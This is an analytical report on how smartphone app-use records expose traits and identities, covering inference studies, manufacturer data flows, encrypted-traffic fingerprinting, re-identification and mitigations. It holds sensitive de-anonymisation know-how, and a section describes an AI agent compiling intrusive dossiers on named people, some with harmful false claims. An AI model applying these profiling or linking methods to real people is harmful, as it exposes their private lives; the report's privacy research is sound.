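Average accuracy across the six traits was about ten percentage points higher for people with 100 apps than for people with 20, but it fell again for people with more than 150. Malmi and Weber conclude that using a lot of apps increases privacy. However, they compared different people, and those with more than 150 apps may be unusual in other ways, so the result does not show that Anna could hide her traits by using more apps.

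### Baselines and rare traits

Seneviratne and colleagues studied only 218 people. They trained their classifiers on half of the people and tested them on the other half, using five random splits. The classifier they examined most closely used app categories and words from the apps' descriptions, and predicted gender with an average accuracy of about 70%. But 131 of the 218 people were men, so always answering "man" would have been right about 60% of the time. One of their weaker classifiers seems to have done almost exactly that, with an accuracy of 60.2% and an AUC of 0.500.

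More data makes these predictions considerably more accurate. Malmi and Weber predicted gender with 68% accuracy when they cut their dataset to 174 people, 14 percentage points lower than with the full dataset.

Accuracy is even less informative when a trait is rare. Suppose software looks for a health condition that affects 1% of people. It flags 90% of those who have the condition and clears 90% of those who don't. These are the results for 10,000 people:

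| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people, or 8.3%, have the condition. A test with equal numbers of people with and without it would not reveal this problem, because 90% of the flags would be right. Overall accuracy does not reveal it either. This software is right about 90% of people, but software that flagged nobody would be right about 99%.

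With a stricter threshold, the software might find only half of the people with the condition but wrongly flag 1% of the others. It would then flag 149 people, of whom 50, about a third, would have the condition.

The usefulness of such a test depends on how someone uses the result. Flagged people in the table are about eight times as likely as average to have the condition, which could justify offering them a free check-up. That would also be accurate enough for an advertiser, who loses little by showing an advertisement to the wrong person. But a data broker that sold the flagged group as a list of patients would mislabel 990 people.

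### Depression and other health conditions

Detecting depression early could help people get treatment sooner, so researchers have good reason to look for signs of it in phone data. *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones* (2025) uses explainable machine learning, methods that show which features of the data led to a result. A doctor could then see, for example, whether the software had flagged someone because of heavy phone use at night.

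Small samples make results in this area uncertain. *LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) cites StudentLife, a 2014 study that followed 48 college students for a term and compared their phone data with their mental health and academic performance. If ten of the 48 students had depression, missing one more of them would lower the share of cases found by ten percentage points.

A model can also appear to detect depression when it has only recognised the person. Suppose Anna has depression throughout a study, and researchers put some of her days in the training data and others in the test data. The model can recognise the test days as Anna's and repeat the label it learned for her. This is a realistic concern because software can often match a day of app use to the right person among hundreds. Researchers can avoid this form of data leakage by keeping all of each person's days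 in the same set.

A clinic might use the score to offer someone help, while an insurer or employer might use it to avoid insuring or hiring them.

### Seven traits from mini-apps

Super-apps such as Alipay and WeChat contain many mini-apps for tasks like ordering food, calling a taxi or paying bills. In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much Alipay's records of mini-app use reveal about users. They invited 38 million active users, and fewer than 1% agreed to take part. Removing anyone who withheld a trait or whose answers did not match Alipay's records left 219,826 people.

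Each sample combined a list of up to 200 recently used mini-apps with a record of which buttons the person pressed during a 100-second window. The list included each mini-app's category and the number of times the person had opened it in the past 30 days. Button presses go beyond an app-usage log because they show what someone did inside an app.

The model was a transformer, a neural network that weighs each item in a sequence against all the others. Cai and colleagues trained it on 200 people, used another 200 to adjust it, and tested it on everyone else. They chose a small training set to simulate an attack by an employee who can see mini-app histories but not personal details, and who finds the traits of a few hundred users in leaked databases.

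The model's accuracy averaged 65.2% across the seven traits, compared with about 44% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some answers are much more common than others. The next table shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and how the model performed on samples where its confidence was above 90%.

| Trait | Most common answer | Samples above 90% confidence | Accuracy on those samples |
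|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, 50.3% | 11.0% | 97.7% |
| Type of city (three groups) | Middle group, 43.4% | 12.0% | 97.3% |
| Age (four groups) | 18 to 39, 38.0% | 23.9% | 98.6% |
| Owns property | No, 51.4% | 4.9% | 99.0% |
| Owns a vehicle | No, 79.0% | 14.7% | 91.9% |
| Married | Yes, 69.7% | 19.9% | 93.5% |
| Has children | Yes, 53.6% | 25.8% | 91.3% |

Always choosing the most common answer would be right about 55% of the time on average, so the model gained ten percentage points. The list of mini-apps, which is the closest match to an app-usage log, gave 61.1% accuracy on its own, a gain of six points. Button presses alone gave 54.4%, slightly below the baseline.

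The paper's abstract emphasises a much higher figure, 95.5%, which is the average accuracy on the 16.1% of samples with confidence above 90%. For such a figure to be useful, the model's confidence has to be realistic, and neural networks are often overconfident. Cai and colleagues corrected this by dividing the model's scores by a number *t*, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

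confidence = largest value of exp(oᵢ/t) / Σ exp(oⱼ/t)

Here oᵢ is the score for answer *i*. If the scores for "married" and "single" are 3 and 0, the confidence is 95% when *t* is 1 and 82% when *t* is 2. The researchers set *t* using the second group of 200 people, so that confidence would match accuracy as closely as possible.

On the remaining 84% of samples, accuracy works out to about 59%, not far above the 55% baseline. This might not matter to an attacker, who can keep the confident guesses and discard the rest. Cai and colleagues point out that 1% of a billion users is still ten million people.

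Many of the clues came from the use of particular mini-apps. Vehicle owners opened the mini-app of the fuel company Sinopec 3.1 times on average, and people without a vehicle almost never did. People without property opened housing rental mini-apps, which property owners hardly used. The model may have made confident predictions about property ownership for so few people because someone who hasn't recently looked for a flat or paid a household bill leaves few clues.

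### Pre-trained user models

A company that wants to predict many things about its users can train one general model and then adapt it. Zhang, Hou and colleagues presented such a model in *Pre-training General User Representation with Multi-type APP Behaviors* (2024), using data that 5.5 million customers of a large phone manufacturer had agreed to share. The data covered two weeks of app openings, three months of installations and removals, and the apps currently on each phone.

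The first stage, pre-training, needs no labels such as age or gender. The model practises on four tasks whose answers are already in the records:

- It uses the first half of a person's app openings to predict how often each app appears in the second half.
- It compresses a person's installations and removals into a list of numbers, then tries to reconstruct them.
- It learns to give different numbers to the apps a person installed and the apps that person removed.
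- It learns to match a person's recent app openings with the same person's installations and removals, and to separate them from other people's.

The last task is a form of linking, but Zhang and colleagues used it only to combine the two kinds of record and did not measure how often it would find the right person in a large group.

After pre-training, the model represents each person with 64 numbers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will become an active user, to predict gender, and to find lapsed players who are likely to return to a game. In the advertising task, adding the 64 numbers raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.633.

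The AUC for gender was 0.66, better than the 0.59 to 0.65 of the eight other methods tested but far below Malmi and Weber's 0.90. The two studies used different people, apps and labels, so the gap could have several causes. One may be compression, since 64 numbers can't preserve information about every rare app. When Malmi and Weber compressed their own app lists to 48 numbers per person, accuracy for gender fell from 82.3% to 76.9%.

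The main advantage of pre-training is that a company can reuse the result. In one test with about five million users, pre-training took 33 hours and fine-tuning took about four. The company can store the 64 numbers and add them to other models, including ones for purposes nobody had in mind when the company collected the data.

### Guesses by language models

Large language models can guess traits without labelled users, because they have already learned from text that, for example, people who buy fuel probably drive. Alajrami and colleagues gave nine such models a day of phone activity and asked them to describe the owner's age, job, sleep, finances, health habits and other traits. With complete logs, the models scored between 69 and 77 out of 100.

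These scores are weak evidence of how well a model could infer real people's traits, because another language model generated all 1,600 owners and then generated logs to match them. Alajrami and colleagues warn that real logs may be less coherent. The generated logs also included search queries, content viewed and purchases, which app-usage logs don't record. The researchers did not test how well a model would score by guessing a typical person's traits without seeing a log.

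*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) studied guesses about real people, but did not test app-usage logs. The researchers recruited 465 adults in the United States and built an app, Priva-See, that collected their calendars, contacts, current location and ten photos, as well as reminders on iPhones. The app gave priority to photos likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". Language models drafted guesses about each participant from these data and selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate, which the participant then rated.

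Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About one in twelve guesses concerned a medical condition, including a correct guess that a participant had ADHD and took a particular drug for it.

Radway and colleagues compare these results with an earlier finding that major data brokers were right about people's gender and age group only 24.4% of the time. But the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while Priva-See's models could choose what to guess. Nearly a quarter of the models' guesses were about the user "or someone close to them", which makes them easier to get right. On the other hand, a company could analyse far more than ten photos and spend longer than the three minutes per person that Radway and colleagues allowed.

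### Wrong guesses and how people react

A third of the errors that participants identified in Priva-See's guesses and reasoning were wrong assumptions about income. The models sometimes inferred that people were wealthy because they lived in a wealthy area. Another 19% involved the wrong time, such as treating an activity the person had given up as current, and 12% involved the wrong person. In one case, Priva-See inferred from photos of a participant's daughter that the participant owned or rode a horse.

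App-usage logs could lead to similar mistakes. A child may play games on a parent's phone, and a dating app may keep running in the background after its owner has stopped using it.

Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak, at 0.26, and it doesn't show that accuracy itself reassures people, because harmless facts, such as someone's line of work, may be both easier to guess and easier to accept. When an accurate guess made participants uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was sensitive or private.

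Participants reacted differently to wrong inferences. One, whose income Priva-See had overestimated, feared that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. Another was happy for people to think they had a high income.

After seeing the guesses, participants were less comfortable giving apps access to their photos, calendars, location and contacts. The change was largest for photos, and 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions. However, Radway and colleagues asked about this immediately after the study and did not check what participants did later. They also acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

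## Who obtains app-use records, and the harm that follows

Refusing permissions blocks only one of the ways app-use records leave a phone. The operating system, the manufacturer, advertising companies and nearby eavesdroppers can all learn something about which apps a person uses, and some of them also receive an email address or a permanent device number. Researchers have measured several of these data flows directly. There is much less evidence that anyone has used app-use records to harm people, and the best-known cases of tracking people through their phones relied on location data.

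### The operating system, the app store and the manufacturer

The operating system has the most complete record of app use because it opens and closes the apps. The app store has a record of each customer's downloads, but a download doesn't show whether or when someone used the app. Most people with Android phones get their apps from Google Play, which requires a Google account, so their downloads are linked to a known account from the start.

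Manufacturers add their own software to Android. In *On the data privacy practices of Android OEMs*, Liu, Patras and Leith (2023) measured what this software transmits. They reset one phone each from Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Realme, refused all optional data sharing during set-up, and decrypted the phones' internet traffic as it passed through a Wi-Fi access point they controlled.

| Phone | Record of app use that it sent | Installed apps |
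|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 | Every opening and closing of a window in every app, and how long the window stayed open | Sent the list |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | Windows viewed in several Samsung apps, with times; phone calls made and received | Sent the list |
| Huawei P10 Lite | Events in one preinstalled app; the name of any app in which the owner typed, with the time and the number of characters | Sent details of each new app |
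| Realme 6 Pro | Events in one preinstalled app | Sent the list |

According to the paper's abstract, all four makers collect the list of installed apps, but in its results the Huawei phone did not send this list. The phone did send details of each new app to a scanning service, so a company that stored those details could build much the same list.

The Xiaomi records are more detailed than an app-usage log because they include the windows used within an app. An app can have separate windows for reading messages and making calls, so the records can show roughly what someone was doing. The phone sent them with its IMEI (a number that identifies the handset and survives a factory reset), the SIM card number, and the Google advertising ID, which advertisers use to recognise a phone across apps. When the researchers signed in to a Xiaomi account, the phone sent their email address with another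 permanent identifier that it also sent with the app records, so Xiaomi could work out whose records they were without a neural network.

The Huawei phone's typing records went to Microsoft, which supplied the keyboard. Few people would think of a keyboard as a source of app-use records. The typing records would include messaging and searches but miss apps in which the owner only reads or watches.

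Liu and colleagues tested one model per maker, running Android 9 or 10 in Europe, so their findings may not describe newer phones or those sold elsewhere. They measured what the phones sent, not how long the companies kept the data or what they did with it. Their privacy ranking is less useful than the measurements because it counts only the identifiers that each phone sent. Samsung therefore ranks worse than Xiaomi, although only Xiaomi logged every app. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

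Other studies confirm that some manufacturers store app-use records. For *Chinese App User's Needs Profile*, a Chinese phone company gave researchers access to a month of records from its servers, listing each app's name and the time of each use. The participants agreed to this and entered their phone's IMEI at the end of a questionnaire. The researchers analysed anonymised data on the company's platform, but the procedure shows that an IMEI was enough to find one person's records. Sekara and colleagues also used records from one manufacturer's customers, as did the pre-trained model described in the previous section.

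### Other apps, advertisers and data brokers

Android users can give an app permission to read the usage log of the whole phone. According to *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*, such an app could make a reasonable guess about who is using the phone even when that person has logged out. The study's results support this only when the app's developer has an earlier log from the same person and is choosing among hundreds of people. Among millions of customers, the app would need additional clues.

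Apps without this permission can still record when people use them. A company whose advertising or measurement code is built into many apps can use the advertising ID to combine the records from each phone into an app-usage log. This log covers only the apps that contain the company's code.

Owners can reset their advertising ID, but their new records may still be linkable to the old ones. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* warns that the pattern of use across several apps can act as a signature even without a device number or username. However, the 21 common apps it tested included Phone, Clock and Settings, which would not normally contain an advertising company's code. It is unclear how well the method works with only the apps that advertisers can observe.

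Advertising auctions spread these records further. When an app has space for an advertisement, an exchange can offer the space to many companies at once in a message called a bid request. The message usually names the app and often includes the advertising ID and the phone's location, so it amounts to one entry in an app-usage log. Companies that lose the auction still receive the message, and some have collected such messages to sell.

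Data brokers have sold location records on a large scale, and journalists and regulators have examined several of these datasets. Sales of complete app-usage logs are much less well documented. Liu and colleagues found that app-use records were sent to manufacturers, Microsoft and Google, but this is not evidence that any of these companies sold them. The advertising ID would still make such records easy to combine with purchased data, because some companies offer to supply the name, postal address and email address behind an advertising ID.

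### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of internet traffic, but an observer can still see the time, size and direction of each packet of data a phone sends or receives. Streaming video tends to arrive in large, regular bursts, while a text chat produces small, irregular ones. Software trained on examples from known apps can therefore guess which app produced a stretch of traffic. A series of these guesses forms an approximate app-usage log, which the observer can collect without access to the phone.

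*Smartphone User Fingerprinting on Wireless Traffic* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes U-Print, a system that tries to recognise the person using the phone as well as the apps. It records Wi-Fi traffic from outside a home or office without knowing the network's password. One set of neural networks recognises the apps and what people do in them, such as text or voice chat. U-Print then estimates how many people are present and sorts the sequences of behaviour into that many groups. This lets it follow someone even when the phone changes its network address, as modern phones do to prevent tracking.

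U-Print recognised people with 98.4% accuracy, but the test involved only 12 people and 40 apps, in three locations. Random guessing among 12 people would be right 8.3% of the time. A household or small office could realistically have 12 people, so the result may be relevant to a neighbour or employer who wants to know who is present. It is weak evidence that the method could identify someone in a whole town. U-Print's groups are also unnamed, so an observer would need another way to find out which person each group represents.

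*What-App?*, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, describes an attack on mobile networks. The attacker places a device between the phone and the base station that relays the encrypted traffic and records each packet's size, time and direction. Software then plots one minute of traffic as an image, with time on one axis and packet size on the other, and a CNN classifies it. The image resembles a day image, but the CNN recognises the app rather than the person. The attacker must already know something about the target, such as a phone number or social media account.

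On the researchers' own network, the CNN distinguished 49 activities in 40 apps with 99.02% accuracy. This figure may be too high because the one-minute samples began five seconds apart, so neighbouring samples shared 55 seconds of traffic. The paper reports an 80/10/10 split into training, validation and test data, but not whether the split was random. If it was, nearly every test sample had a near-copy in the training data, like the blurred versions of each day in the study of 15 students.

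The tests on commercial networks used newly collected traffic, so they avoid this problem. They covered six activities in four apps, and accuracy varied widely.

| Activity | Samsung S8 | Pixel 5 | iPhone 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 71% | 70% | 97% |
| Facebook | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| WhatsApp text chat | 14% | 57% | not tested |
| WhatsApp video call | 84% | 60% | not tested |
| Line text chat | 23% | 74% | not tested |
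| Line video call | 52% | 100% | not tested |

Accuracy averaged about 77% on the Pixel 5, the phone model that supplied the training data, and 51% on the Samsung. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the maximum packet size, which varies between phones. In a single test of YouTube on an iPhone over 5G, accuracy was 66.67%. The CNN recognised five versions of YouTube every time but never recognised an older one that used a different protocol, so app updates can also affect accuracy. An observer could use this method to build a rough log of a known person's app use, but would sometimes record the wrong app.

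Traffic can also contain clues about a person's wellbeing. For *From Packets to Patterns*, Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026) enrolled 42 students for seven weeks and had enough data to analyse 25. The students' phones sent all their traffic through the researchers' VPN, a relay server, which recorded the timing and amount of traffic and the domain names of the services the phones contacted. The researchers trained a transformer to learn patterns from these data, then compared the patterns with weekly questionnaires about sleep, stress and loneliness.

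They separated lasting differences between people from changes within one person:

score = a + b × x̄ᵢ + c × (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)

Here xᵢₜ is the strength of a pattern, such as late-night activity, for person *i* in week *t*, and x̄ᵢ is that person's average. A large *b* means that people who are generally more active late at night have higher stress scores, while a large *c* means that Anna's score rises in weeks when she is more active at night than usual.

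Stress was mainly related to lasting differences between people, loneliness to changes from week to week, and disturbed sleep to both. The changes in loneliness are the most relevant to privacy, because they suggest that a network operator who observes someone for long enough might notice when that person's life gets worse. But these are associations from 124 weekly observations of 25 students. Mahmood and colleagues did not try to identify anyone, but they avoided collecting demographic information, partly because it would have made the participants easier to re-identify.

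### Putting a name to a nameless record

Many of the possible harms begin when someone links a pseudonymised log to a name using a second dataset. The two datasets often share a device number or advertising ID, like those in the Xiaomi records. If the company has removed or changed these identifiers, the attacker has to match behaviour across the datasets instead.

Research has found separately that people's app fingerprints are distinctive and that software can match some people's earlier and later logs. But neither the recognition studies nor the measurement studies of manufacturers report a case in which someone outside a research project identified a person from an app-usage log alone. This is weak reassurance, since anyone who did it would have little reason to publish the method. Ordinary identifiers also often make behavioural matching unnecessary.

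Progress in identifying people from other kinds of data suggests that the risk from app-usage logs could change quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research in which a language model linked pseudonymous online accounts by what their owners had written. It matched about two-thirds of users correctly, compared with less than 1% for an older method, and the researchers estimated a success rate of 35% to 45% among a million candidates. These rates don't apply to app-usage logs, which lack the opinions, places and personal stories found in posts, but they show how much a new method can improve identification.

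### Sensitive apps and the tracking of individuals

Exposing a sensitive trait takes fewer steps when the log already names the phone's owner. Someone sees the name of an app, draws a conclusion about that person, and acts on it or tells others. Liu and colleagues' examples are a Muslim prayer app, a gay dating app, a period tracker and a mental health app. Times and durations add detail, such as how often the owner prays or looks for a date. A family or an employer may act on the conclusion even if it is wrong.

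The best-documented case of this harm combined app data with location. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available records of app signals to link a senior official of the US bishops' conference to Grindr, and he resigned. The records had no names, but The Pillar identified him from a device that appeared at his office and home. An app-usage log without locations would still have contained the damaging fact, the use of Grindr, but The Pillar would have needed another way to connect it to him.

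The same method could be used against a reporter. A phone that is at the reporter's home at night and at a newspaper during the day is easy to pick out in location data, and the other places it goes may reveal whom the reporter meets. App-use records could add evidence of contact between people who never meet. If an investigator had logs from a reporter and an official, times when both opened the same messaging app in the same minute might suggest a conversation.

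Such coincidences are stronger evidence when people use the app less often. Suppose the reporter and the official each open WhatsApp 40 times at random moments during a 16-hour day. By chance, they would open it in the same minute about 1.7 times a day (40 × 40 / 960). With a less common app that each opens three times a day, this would happen about once in 107 days, so several coincidences in a week would stand out. Timestamps could therefore endanger confidential sources, but this calculation is not evidence that anyone has used app logs in this way.

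Intelligence agencies may have both the data and the means to identify people from their app use. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that this AI can probably map relationships and track movements. The agencies do this almost entirely in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the data includes app-use records.

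### Could police cut 1,000 phones to ten?

Paul Taylor, who co-wrote *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*, suggested that police could use app logs to find a suspect's new phone. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Your Identity a Concern?*, he said they could reduce about 1,000 candidates to ten, "with only a 25% risk of missing them". The 25% comes from the experiment with 780 people, which differs from a police search in ways that make the figure unreliable.

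The software ranked 780 known people by how well they fitted one unnamed day of app use, whereas police would need to rank 1,000 unnamed phones by how well they fitted one known suspect. A suspect with very ordinary habits might fit hundreds of those phones well, even if the software ranked that suspect near the top for their own phone. The software also had six days of labelled data from all 780 people, while police would normally have an earlier log only for the suspect.

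The experiment also involved no change of phone and no long gap between records, whereas a suspect's new phone might have different preinstalled apps, and the police's older records could be months out of date. Someone who buys a second phone to avoid detection may also use it only for a few calls and messages. But police might have several weeks of data from each phone instead of one day, which would make people easier to tell apart. The true risk of missing the suspect could therefore be higher or lower than 25%.

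Even if the figure were right, most of the ten phones would belong to innocent people. The result also depends heavily on whether the suspect's new phone is among the 1,000.

| Chance that the suspect's phone is among the 1,000 | Chance that it is among the ten | Average chance for each of the ten phones | Innocent people on the list, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 7.5% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 3.8% | 9.6 |
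| 10% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 9.9 |

The phone at the top of the list would be more likely to be the suspect's than the tenth, so the average leaves out some useful information. The list could still help as a lead, since police might compare the ten phones with shop records or with places the suspect is known to visit. It would be very poor grounds for an arrest. To produce it, police would also have to obtain the app-use records of at least 999 people who are not suspects, which the law may or may not allow.

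A fair test would involve a few hundred volunteers who change phones. Researchers would train the software on logs from the old phones, then use it to rank all the new phones as possible matches for each volunteer. They would repeat the search without the volunteer's own new phone to measure how often the software correctly reports no match.

### Detailed profiles for about $100

An investigator with a list of ten names used to have a lot of work left to do. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks using software tools, have made that work much cheaper. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about volunteers, at one-eighteenth of the cost.

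*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) describes the comparison, in which three investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as their families, relationships and homes.

| | Average cost per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
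| AI agent | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer. Seven volunteers are a small sample, and the investigators could not interview anyone or visit places, which they might do in a normal case. The comparison therefore shows how much cheaper online research has become, but it provides little evidence about investigations that involve work away from a computer.

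The researchers also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at a cost of about $100 per dossier. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The 89 volunteers who read theirs and completed the questionnaire rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of the time a person would need to produce something similar was 30 hours, which would cost $2,160 at the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour.

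The agent did not use app-usage logs, but it makes checking the candidates for an uncertain match much cheaper. At those rates, checking a shortlist of ten people would cost about $1,000 with the agent and $21,600 with investigators. The agent needs a name to start from, so this works only if the shortlist has names or account details.

Dossiers could also make it easier to find a particular person in app logs. An attacker who wants to find Anna in a pseudonymised dataset needs to know some of her apps, and people reveal these in public. A shared running route, a chess profile or a recording on a birdwatching site each suggests a particular app. An agent could collect such clues from years of posts and then look for a log containing all of those apps. Paleka and colleagues did not test this, but their agent combined similar clues. For example, it could infer a person's time zone from the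 times at which they saved changes to code.

Planting false clues may offer little protection. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, describes a trial that added small falsehoods to one volunteer's online traces, including a fictional girlfriend and a changed birth year. The agent's dossier included a note that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, increasing the cost of the search by 5%. One volunteer is too few to show how well such decoys work in general.

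### Mistaken identification

A wrong match can do more harm than no match. If someone treats the software's first candidate as the answer, as police have done with face recognition, the log's contents become part of the wrong person's file. Mistakes may be harder to notice with app logs than with faces, because investigators can compare two photographs by eye but can't easily judge whether two long lists of app openings belong to the same person.

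Permanent device numbers can cause mistakes too. A phone's IMEI stays the same when its owner sells it or gives it away. If a company assumed that the same IMEI meant the same person, it could add the second owner's dating or gambling apps to the first owner's profile.

A detailed profile can then make the mistake more convincing. Antipov reports that about 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. When the researchers closely checked 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were uncertain. This error rate is low, but it still means quite a few mistakes in 12,800 words. 爱范儿 adds that 13% of the false statements the researchers assessed could have caused major harm.

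Some of the agent's errors were harmless, such as identifying a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of a volunteer's sister. A more serious error was falsely accusing a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. The volunteer said such an accusation could end a career. These dossiers were about the right people, who could correct them, but someone whose name was wrongly attached to a stranger's app log might never learn that the profile existed.

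### Risks to children

App-use records could expose children in much the same way as adults, but children have less say in who collects the records. A school app and a few games suggest a child's age. The times of use can show when the child gets up, travels home and is awake at night. A company could use these times to choose when to show advertisements, and someone intending harm could use them to learn when the child is likely to be alone.

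In the best relevant evidence, software matched 54 of the 243 Danish teenagers to their own later logs. The data cover six weeks, which is too short a period to tell whether a record made at 14 would still identify the same person at 20. None of the studies of app logs documents a child being harmed because of such a log.

### Self-censorship

Surveillance can harm people even if nobody ever identifies them. Someone who believes others can see which apps they use may avoid a mental health app, a news app that the government dislikes, or an app for meeting other gay people. This harm depends on what people believe, so inaccurate recognition software could cause it as easily as accurate software.

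There is little direct evidence on whether people censor themselves when their app use is recorded. About half of the participants in the Priva-See study said they would change how they grant permissions, but restricting an app's access to photos is sensible caution rather than self-censorship. A better study would record which apps people actually use before and after they learn that a company logs their app use, and compare the change with that of a similar group who were not told.

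As profiling gets cheaper, people have more reason to worry. Paleka and colleagues argue that ordinary people used to be protected because investigating them was difficult, and that without legal limits AI will give governments unprecedented power over speech. According to 爱范儿, 42% of the study's participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. These volunteers had just read dossiers about themselves, so their views may be stronger than those of the general public. Their answers concern what AI companies should do, and don't show whether the volunteers became more careful about what they wrote, read or installed.

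## Technical ways to make app-use records less identifying

The most reliable protection is to stop apps from seeing which other apps the phone's owner uses, because records that are never collected can't identify anyone. Android and iOS both restrict this but leave gaps. Once a company has the records, it has to alter them to make them less identifying, and most alterations that do this also make the records less useful.

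### What Android lets apps see

An Android app needs a special permission to read the whole phone's usage log. According to Android Developers' *UsageStatsManager*, the owner has to grant it in the phone's settings. Each app can still read its own events without this permission, and advertising companies can combine events from different apps.

Android keeps individual events for only a few days, which limits how much history a newly installed app can read. But an app that keeps its access can copy the events regularly and build up a record of any length.

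Google has been developing a coarser alternative, which Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026) lists among the additions to a July 2026 test version of Android. With a separate permission, an app can request usage totals for periods such as a day. Android Developers' *AppUsageDurationQuery* limits requests to the past 30 days. The totals don't show what time of day or in what order the owner used the apps. However, Shaw and colleagues identified many people from daily totals alone, so this permission would still give an app an identifying record.

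Android also restricts access to the list of installed apps. Since Android 11, apps built for that version or later cannot see most other installed apps by default. Android Developers' *Declare package visibility needs* explains that developers must name the other apps their app needs to see, or describe what those apps do. A photo editor, for example, could ask to see apps that accept JPEG images.

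An app needs a broader permission to see every installed app. Google Play's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* allows this for apps such as antivirus tools, file managers and browsers. Developers may not sell app lists collected with the permission, or share them for advertising or analytics. Banking apps can get a temporary exception for security purposes, but not for personal loans.

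A developer may be able to get an identifying list of apps without the broad permission. In the Menthal data, the 60 most popular apps were enough to distinguish nearly everyone, and a developer could name 60 apps individually. Google Play's reviewers might object, but the technical filter would not stop the developer.

Preinstalled apps are the largest gap. Liu and colleagues point out that Google Play's restrictions don't apply to system apps, because these don't come from the store. Manufacturers' software can also hold permissions that ordinary apps can't get. A change to Android's source code, recorded in e Foundation's *Allow system apps to be granted android.permission.PACKAGE_USAGE_STATS*, made the usage-access permission available to system apps. Refusing this permission to every downloaded app therefore doesn't protect users from a manufacturer that logs app use, as Xiaomi did.

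### What iPhones let apps see

iOS does not let ordinary apps read the phone's usage log. Parental control apps can use Apple's Screen Time interfaces instead, which identify other apps by opaque tokens, meaning codes that the developer can't translate into names. In a 2022 presentation, Apple explained that these interfaces can also run a developer's code when a time window starts or ends, or when use of an app passes a threshold. Detailed usage reports appear in an isolated part of the app that can't send data over the network.

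The tokens hide app names, but a developer could record when each threshold alert arrives and build a rough record of when the owner uses the phone. It is unclear how identifying that record would be, since it would depend on how many thresholds the developer set.

Researchers can apply to Apple for access to SensorKit, which reports app use by category without naming the apps. Schmitt and colleagues used a method that doesn't need Apple's approval. Their participants set up an iPhone automation for each monitored app. Whenever that app opened, the automation triggered *one sec*, which recorded the time.

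Participants set up each automation themselves, so they could see what the researchers were collecting. The setup was inconvenient enough that only 312 of the 400 Danish teenagers who enrolled managed to install the app and its automations. Many of the teenagers were still recognisable from the resulting logs.

### Replacing names with codes

Replacing names with codes leaves behaviour just as distinctive. In Sekara and colleagues' data, codes replaced the names of both users and apps, yet nearly all the yearly fingerprints were unique.

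Replacing app names with codes makes it harder to search for a known app. An attacker who knows that Anna uses a hearing-aid app must first find out which code stands for it. Companies often create these codes with a hash function, which turns each name into a fixed string of characters. If anyone can calculate the same hash, the attacker can hash every app name on Google Play and find the matching code. Mixing a secret key into each name before hashing prevents this, although the codes with the most users will still probably belong to the most popular apps.

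Android owners can reset their advertising ID and, since Android 12, turn it off so that apps see only zeros. Resetting the ID does little if the phone sends the new one with a permanent number, as the Xiaomi phone did, because the company receiving them can immediately link the new ID to the old one.

Phones send some identifiers unnecessarily. Three of the four phones sent a permanent device number when checking for system updates, although every phone of the same model receives the same update. Manufacturers could remove the number without making the check less useful.

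### Removing rare apps and grouping the rest

Before sharing its data, a company could delete rare apps, which make people easy to single out. This is called suppression. It could also replace each app with a broad category, which is called generalisation. Among the five invented people from the section on unicity, Chess and Birdsong have one user each, so suppression removes both. Generalisation puts Maps and the bus timetable under travel; Spotify, Chess and Birdsong under leisure; and WhatsApp under communication.

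| Data shared | Singled out by their two rarest entries | Singled out by their complete fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| All six apps | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Without Chess and Birdsong | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Three categories | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Deleting rare apps from the records prevents most attackers who know only two of a person's apps from identifying that person. It has no effect here on an attacker who also knows which apps each person does not use, because the combination of common apps is still distinctive.

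Both changes protect only modestly against attribute inference. Each lowered Malmi and Weber's accuracy in predicting gender by eight or nine percentage points when they fitted their classifier to the reduced data, as an attacker who knew about the change would.

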